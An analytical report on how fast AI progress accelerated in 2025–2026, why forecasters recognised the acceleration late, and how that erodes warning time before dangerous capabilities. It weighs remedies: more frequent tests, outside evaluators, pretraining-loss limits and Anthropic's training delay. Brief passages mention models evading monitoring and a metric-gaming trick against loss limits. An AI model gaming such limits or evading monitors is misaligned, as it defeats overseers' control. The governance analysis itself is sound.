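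*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was one of the more accurate forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. However, anyone who always expects rapid progress will look like a better forecaster than they are when progress accelerates. Eighteen months of acceleration can't show whether company leaders and the *AI 2027* team had better judgement or a bias that happened to suit the period.

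Studies that pick out recession years in hindsight make economists look over-optimistic, and scoring AI forecasts over an unusually fast period similarly makes forecasters look as if they underestimate progress. Forecasts on different questions are also related. If progress in general is faster than expected, most of them will miss in the same direction, so several misses are not much more evidence than one.

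### Late recognition or ordinary error?

Todd attributes some of his errors to recognizing the change in trend late. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had corrected this by the end of the year, and his later forecasts were more accurate. His early forecasts resemble those of economists who revise only part of the way towards new information.

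But this explains little of his largest miss. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it scored 94 per cent 13 months later. If the true pace was 1.9 times the old one and he assumed 1.45 times, halfway between the two, he would have expected those 13 months of progress to take 17, which puts the score in early 2027. If progress sped up another 1.9 times from October 2025, as it may have done at Anthropic, the same reasoning gives early 2028, still well before 2030.

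Todd names an ordinary error as another cause. He had treated equal steps in percentage points as equal amounts of progress, but going from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as going from 10 to 20. A forecaster who knew the exact pace could still make that mistake. Mathematical ability may also have improved faster than general ability. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

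Cotra's January forecast of time horizons is closer to late recognition. She gave an 80 per cent chance that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be below about 40 hours, but the trend since 2024 pointed to more than 60. On a logarithmic scale, her median of 24 hours was only about a sixth of the way from the long-run trend to the faster trend since 2024.

After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours if anyone could measure it. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody may ever be able to score either forecast properly.

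The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has the clearest record of revising its forecasts. It forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives the median dates of two of its forecasters, taken from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

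| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August the group felt "somewhat more confident" because its modelling and evidence had improved. It also took some encouragement from getting similar dates with three methods, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up coding, and revenue. These methods were less independent than they looked, because each set only the effective compute that an Automated Coder would need, and all three shared the rest of the model. The agreement between private economists and the IMF was weak evidence for a similar reason.

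Three months later, METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the study to calculate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4 per cent. The whole group now expects that 2027 will probably bring AI able to replace a company's human researchers, which is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

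All three revisions went in the same direction, which is what slow updating produces. But three revisions in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and the April update's subtitle, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", suggests that an earlier revision went the other way. The November surprise also depends on METR's estimate, which might be too high.

One forecast about acceleration itself is still unresolved. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple its pace before 2029. Tripling meant that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 8 per cent.

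If the 1.9-fold speed-up of 2024 and Anthropic's later one multiply, the company's pace is about 3.6 times the industry's pace before 2024. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different indexes and the pace would have to last two years, but 8 per cent now looks low.

These cases support a weaker premise than the original one. AI forecasters adjusted too slowly to the faster trend, but recognizing it earlier would have corrected only some of their error, because much of it had other causes.

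### What developers know that economists don't

AI developers can observe models months before the public sees them, whereas nobody can observe next year's economy. The charts that Kaplan published on 4 December include unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. OpenAI had published a similar chart in November that also ended with an unreleased model. Kaplan notes that companies rarely share such data.

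These models helped METR see that Anthropic's progress had changed slope rather than jumped once. But access to the data doesn't guarantee the right conclusion. Anthropic had its own scores all along, and in August its central estimate was still that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two. People with inside information must also decide whether a good result is luck, and they may have commercial reasons to prefer one answer.

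Developers also control part of what they are trying to forecast. A developer can postpone a training run until better data arrive, while a central bank can fight a recession but not postpone it. A developer should also know beforehand about any bend its own plans will cause, such as one from an unusually large run. Developers have less control when rivals keep going, and even less when the extra progress comes from AI's help with research, because slowing down would mean giving up some of that help.

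Developers can test their models directly, and for warning time this is their most important advantage over economists. They can test today's model for a dangerous capability whether or not anyone has noticed a change of trend, while economists can't run an experiment to find out how much output the country will have lost by spring. Testing limits how wrong a developer can be about its own model.

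### A recession ends

American recessions since 1980 have lasted between two and 18 months. Some were over before the NBER announced they had begun. A forecaster who keeps predicting a return to normal growth will therefore be right eventually, and the harm from recognizing a recession late stops growing when it ends. If a faster pace of AI progress lasts, forecasts based on the old trend will be further off each month until somebody notices the change.

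That makes recessions a poor model for the consequences of an acceleration, though they are still useful for studying how quickly people recognize a change. Economists' slowness to recognize booms is a closer match because the change is upward. The NBER's record on recoveries is also a closer match. It has announced them about 15 months late on average, twice the delay for recessions. A lasting change in an economy's growth rate would be closer still, but such changes are much rarer than recessions and so offer less evidence.

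The acceleration in AI could end too. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of computing spending. A developer can increase that share many times over at little cost while it is small, but after that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget. Anthropic's results since October 2025 go against this prediction, but they cover only one company and use a different measure.

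Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether AI's help with research will keep progress accelerating and concludes that "it could still go either way". He breaks the feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He concludes from METR's findings that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his view of the second step only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He also thinks the third step is a bit stronger than before.

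### The cost of late recognition

Suppose progress becomes k times as fast and nobody recognises the change for L months. In that time capability rises by as much as it would have in k × L months at the old pace, while the old trend predicts only L months' worth. The difference is

progress beyond the old trend = (k − 1) × L

measured in months at the old pace. If the acceleration ends before anyone recognises it, its length replaces L. The table applies the formula to three lags in AI. Its main estimate uses a speed-up of 1.9, and the last two columns use 1.3 and 3, the ends of METR's broader range for Anthropic.

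| Recognition lag | Case in AI | Recession delay for comparison | At 1.9× | At 1.3× | At 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | October 2025 to Anthropic's slope ratios for Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 6 months for the 1981 recession | 5 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| 13 months | October 2025 to METR's study, November 2026 | 12 months for the 2007 recession, the longest | 12 months | 4 months | 26 months |
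| 20 months | April 2024 to Epoch AI's estimate, December 2025 | None this long for a recession, up to 21 months for a recovery | 18 months | 6 months | 40 months |

The 20-month case fits a speed-up of 1.9 because Epoch AI found a 90 per cent acceleration in 2024. The NBER takes just over seven months on average to announce a recession. With that delay and the same speed-up, the formula gives between six and seven months.

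By these figures, if a developer with a six-month buffer relied on the old trend throughout, it would unknowingly use up nearly all of the buffer during a six-month lag. The unnoticed progress would be almost twice the buffer after a 13-month lag and three times the buffer after a 20-month lag.

Recognition with the shortest lag is also the least certain. In April 2026 people had grounds for suspicion but no agreed finding. That spring Todd thought it was "too early to tell" whether an acceleration had begun. He considered a fluke or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations for Mythos Preview's high score. This was partly because he thought a 1.6-fold increase in researchers' productivity was more realistic than the fourfold gain staff had reported, and a 1.6-fold increase would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times.

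His caution was sensible on the evidence, and economists who predicted a 2023 recession on similar suspicions were wrong. But waiting from April until METR's study in November added seven months to the lag. At 1.9 times the old pace, about six extra months' worth of progress would go unnoticed in that time, as much as the whole buffer.

#### Why the estimates may be too high

A change can be recognized privately months before it is published. By mid-August, ten months after October 2025, Anthropic had a private estimate of a nearly twofold speed-up. Measured to that date, the lag is ten months instead of 13, and the period of unnoticed progress falls from 12 months to nine. Other signs were public before METR's study. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged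 developers to slow down. In the same month, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The company may have suspected the change even earlier. For outsiders, such as a rival developer or a government, the publication date is usually the one that matters.

Testing also limits the loss. Just before a new result arrives, the last one is as old as the testing interval plus the reporting delay. With tests every three months and a one-month delay, a developer that extends the last result at the old pace is wrong by at most 0.9 × 4, or 3.6 months, however long it takes to recognise the bend. With tests every six months, the error can reach 6.3 months, slightly more than the buffer. The larger estimates therefore apply mainly to people who rely on a trend without testing, and to capabilities that developers rarely test.

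Even a developer that tests often will overestimate the time it has left if it hasn't recognised that progress has sped up. If a test shows a gap that would have taken four months to close at the old pace, the developer will expect to have four months when it has about two.

The speed-up may be smaller than 1.9. METR found 1.4 when it included all developers' models, and the way the indexes space their scores may have exaggerated both bends. At 1.4, about five extra months of progress would go unnoticed during a 13-month lag, leaving about one month of a six-month buffer.

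#### Why they may be too low

After recognising a change of trend, the developer must still agree on the new pace, decide how to respond and change its testing schedule before any buffer gets longer. Each month this takes adds 0.9 months of progress beyond the old trend. If models continue to outgrow the tests, the next lag could be longer than the last.

The formula also treats the new pace as constant. Suppose Anthropic's pace instead climbed steadily from October 2025 and averaged 1.9 times the old one over 13 months. Only about two and a half months of extra progress would have built up by April, half the estimate in the table. But by November the pace would have reached 2.8 times the old one. If a developer then enlarged its six-month buffer to allow for a pace 1.9 times the old one, the buffer would last about four months instead of six, or less if progress kept accelerating.

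## Ways to regain warning time and what they cost

In the six-month example, a developer working at 1.9 times its old pace can learn of a dangerous model 0.8 months after the model crosses the threshold. The developer can regain warning time by changing any quantity in the warning-time formula, or it can reduce the amount of warning it needs.

| Remedy | What it changes | Worst-case warning time at 1.9× | Notice gained |
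|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.8 months | – |
| Test every month instead of every three | Testing interval | 1.2 months | 2.0 months |
| Report results in a week instead of a month | Reporting delay | −0.1 months | 0.8 months |
| Double the buffer to 12 months | Buffer | 2.3 months | 3.2 months |
| Slow progress from 1.9 to 1.5 times the old pace | Pace | 0 | 0.8 months |
| Finish four of six months' work on safeguards in advance | Preparation time | −0.8 months | None, but the developer needs four months less |

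Monthly tests, weekly reports and a doubled buffer would together give about five months' notice, which is still too little if the safeguards take six months to build.

### Faster tests

Monthly tests add two months of warning in the worst case but only one month on average. They also take a lot of work. In 2025, Anthropic aimed to complete a full round of tests and make the resulting decision in about a month, so a developer testing monthly at that speed would have to start each round as soon as it finished the last.

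A cheaper arrangement is to run automated tests every week and start a full round when the scores rise. If the full round takes a month, the worst-case notice is 1.9 months. But the full round doesn't start if the weekly tests miss a dangerous skill. The Frontier Model Forum notes that automated tests often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do, while studies with human experts take longer but provide better evidence of real risk.

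Developers can also test a model during training, before anyone can use it. To get a meaningful result, testers may have to fine-tune a copy first, which takes time and computing power.

More tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose each round of tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year is 19 per cent with four rounds and 46 per cent with twelve rounds. To get back to 19 per cent with twelve rounds, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate of each round to 1.7 per cent, and would then miss more dangerous models.

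Even continuous tests with instant results would give only 3.2 months of notice in this example, because capabilities improving at 1.9 times the old pace would use up a six-month buffer in that time.

### A wider buffer

To keep a chosen amount of notice w at k times the old pace, a developer needs a buffer of

b = k × (w + d + r)

where d is the testing interval and r the reporting delay. For the original two months of notice, the buffer must grow from 6 months to 11.4 at 1.9 times the old pace, and to 18 at three times. Each extra month of buffer returns only about half a month of notice at the faster pace.

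Widening the buffer means lowering the alarm level, which requires no new tests, but weaker models then set off the alarm. If progress turns out not to have sped up, an 11.4-month buffer gives at least 7.4 months of notice, so a developer that needed two months finishes the work more than five months early. A lower alarm level is also further from the danger threshold, so reaching it is weaker evidence of whether later models will cross that threshold. If today's models are already above the new alarm level, the developer must start work immediately. Google's tracked capability levels reduce this problem by requiring modest safeguards at a lower level of capability.

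### Alarms on leading signs

Some signs of faster progress may appear before the capability itself, so tracking them could give the developer earlier warning. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recommended that Anthropic report signs such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to research.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures of how much AI research AI is doing and how well people oversee it. Companies could fairly easily track the number of researchers, how they use their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to equipment rather than staff. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more work, and checking afterwards how many of AI's errors got past human reviewers takes the most. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive,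 so the paper suggests that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals published.

A single measure can mislead. Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code while its capability index rose at the same rate as before, so an alarm based on AI's share of the code would have been a false alarm. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. For example, they would worry more if companies both used AI for more high-stakes decisions and found more defects in its work.

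*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes more frequent disclosure. Each company would log all its computing work, including which AI agent started each research job, and classify it by whether it improves capabilities. It would publish the share of work in each category, for example every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The company would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities.

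Fortnightly figures would show a shift of computing power towards capabilities research long before a six-monthly report did. But the figures would depend heavily on how projects are classified, since many improve both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong reason to cheat. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

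### Outside evaluators with standing access

METR began its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report on 6 March 2026 and delivered it on 27 April, 52 days later. The review of the August report came 113 days after the date it covered. In the six-month example, a government that learned of a test result after the same 113-day delay would hear about the danger 3.6 months after the crossing in the worst case. Evaluators who already had access and could report within a month would recover 2.7 of those months.

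In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has since begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. He wants the law to require this of all frontier developers.

Outside evaluators give the company's own executives little extra warning time, but they do provide a check on the executives' judgement. For example, Anthropic's February report drew on a survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer available on its most important question was "less than 50 per cent", which METR pointed out could mean anything from 0 to 50 per cent.

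Giving more people access also means more people could leak secrets. Companies limit what evaluators may publish, so an evaluator could see a problem in time but be unable to warn outsiders. Under the February arrangement, Anthropic could veto the whole review. It didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

### Safeguards built before the alarm

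In the worst case at 1.9 times the old pace, a developer that starts six months of safeguard work at the alarm will have a dangerous model without full safeguards for 6.8 months. If it has done four months of that work beforehand, the gap falls to 2.8 months. Each month of preparation shortens the gap by a full month at any pace, even if nobody has noticed the speed-up, while a month of extra buffer shortens it by only about half a month at 1.9 times the old pace.

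Early preparation is the most dependable way to make up for lost warning time, if the developer knows what to build. Encryption and logs of AI agents' work help against many dangers, so they are rarely wasted. But a filter for dangerous biology questions, if built early, may target the wrong questions by the time a model can answer them. Security that would stop the best-equipped states may need research that nobody has done yet.

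Even if the safeguards are finished, 0.8 months without protection still remain if the developer waits for the alarm before switching them on. The developer could instead apply them as soon as a model might be near the threshold, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required. But then legitimate users such as biologists and security researchers would lose some of the model's help, and the safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary.

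### The case against acting early

Anthropic's recent acceleration may be a false alarm about AI speeding up AI research. After METR's study, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, that OpenAI and Anthropic had each sped up once, about twofold, OpenAI in 2024 when it introduced reasoning models and Anthropic in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI helping with research, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. On this view, Anthropic's pace is about twice what it was before 2024, rather than nearly four times.

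If that is right, a developer preparing for ever-faster progress would be preparing for the wrong thing, but it would still need a bigger buffer for the doubled pace, whatever caused it.

How much evidence a developer should wait for depends on how much harm would come from missing an acceleration and how much from acting on a false alarm. If missing one does nine times as much harm, acting is worthwhile once the chance of a real acceleration exceeds 10 per cent. Nobody knows the true ratio, but it differs between remedies. A few extra rounds of tests cost little, so a weak signal justifies them. Holding back a finished model costs far more and needs better evidence. Frequent false alarms may also lead staff to ignore later warnings.

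Competition is a stronger objection to holding models back. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads by one month and delays for two, it postpones the first dangerous model by at most one month, because a rival then builds it. The rival may also have weaker safeguards. The objection applies much less to tests or better security, which a company can fund without slowing down, though they take staff and computing power from other work.

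### Common limits on pretraining loss

A limit that every company observed would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of observing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing such limits partly on pretraining loss. Developers would commit to staying within each limit until they met a concrete milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

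Loss is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and the later model 47 per cent.

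Developers can use loss to forecast how capable a model will be after pretraining, because predicting text well takes knowledge and some reasoning. To predict the next line of a program, a model has to work out what the program does. Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it falls smoothly as training grows, and developers can extrapolate it from small runs to large ones. They can then estimate benchmark scores from the loss. This second step is less reliable for any single skill, particularly one that testers score as pass or fail, so a limit on loss can't replace testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

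#### The bend in OpenAI's loss

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The warning time provided by a buffer of fixed size in loss would have shrunk by the same factor.

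The figures became public about nine months after the bend. OpenAI presumably saw them much earlier, but outsiders would have had warning only if the figures had been published regularly.

The bend may have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI may then have caught up quickly with computing power it already had. If so, the steep fall will end when the backlog runs out, and a forecast that extends it will predict progress that is far too fast.

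The measurement is another possible cause. OpenAI used a small set of its own code, and newer models train with more emphasis on code. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his own company's loss curve. He welcomed shared measures for pacing AI but named three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, explains them:

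1. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning.
2. Developers can change the number through the way they set up training or format the test.
3. A limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The first drawback is large. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. That 22-point gap equals about 17 months of progress at Anthropic's old pace, nearly three times the buffer in the six-month example. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. For example, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137.

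A developer that watched only loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration, the first bend in the trend. OpenAI's loss figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Loss is a useful early sign of one kind of progress, but the 2024 acceleration came from another kind.

The second drawback makes a common limit hard to enforce. Companies measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They worry more about cheating, and give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could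 be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

On the third drawback, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could spend the time under a limit finding better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues similarly note that unused discoveries could pile up. If somebody lifted or broke the limit, capability could jump most of the way back to its old trend and use up a whole buffer at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit pretraining research.

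A limit on loss would at most halve the pace of capability gains, based on the results in Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 for the best models overall. The 95 per cent interval for the reduced pace is 0.35 to 0.75 times the original. If the result applied to a developer working at 1.9 times its old pace, the limit would bring it back to about the old pace and the worst-case notice to about two months. At 0.75, the less favourable end of the interval, the notice would be only 0.2 months.

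Ivanov stresses that the result may not transfer to the leading companies. Under a real limit, those companies would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the slowdown would probably be smaller. Pachocki acknowledges that loss omits advances made after pretraining and proposes using other measurements with it. Kaplan wants to share data with OpenAI and others, and to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss, even by itself, because companies could improve the limit once it existed.

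### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

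Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. At that median, about 94 per cent of the six-week delay disappears.

The main reason is that Anthropic's staff keep looking for better algorithms, with help from the models they already have, and the run that starts in January can use what they find. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, six weeks of research would give the run about 23 per cent more effective compute from the same number of operations. In the meantime, staff can also use the computing power set aside for the run to do experiments. The new model therefore arrives late but stronger, and its successors may be hardly late at all. Anthropic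 mostly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks.

Amodei was arguably trying to solve a different problem from the one the estimate addresses. Nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, so the delay gives the security team the full six weeks, or 1.4 months, before it has to protect the new model. In the six-month example, the delay would raise the worst-case notice from −0.8 months to about 0.5 if only the new model could cross the threshold. But it would add almost no notice if Anthropic could reach the threshold by giving an existing model more reinforcement learning.

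Besides delaying the training run, Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). That could slow progress for longer than the delay does, and the estimate of two to three days covers only the delay.

#### Fourteen days before a model helps with research

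Amodei also announced an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. He suggests that the law should require a longer wait, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
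|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These median estimates from Lifland are very uncertain. They assume that the wait applies throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes, generously, that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

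A 14-day wait adds more time than a six-week delay because it repeats with each new model and directly slows the feedback from better models to faster research. It doesn't stop the feedback, since researchers can keep using the previous model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he now thinks Amodei is proposing to slow to 85. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown, because it thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

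The wait could also give testers time with a finished model before developers use it to speed up work on its successor. Fourteen days is enough for a set of automated tests if nothing goes wrong. But Anthropic once allowed a month for a full round of dangerous-capability tests and a decision, so developers could be using the model again before anyone had the results. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for the full round and at least a month to act on the results.
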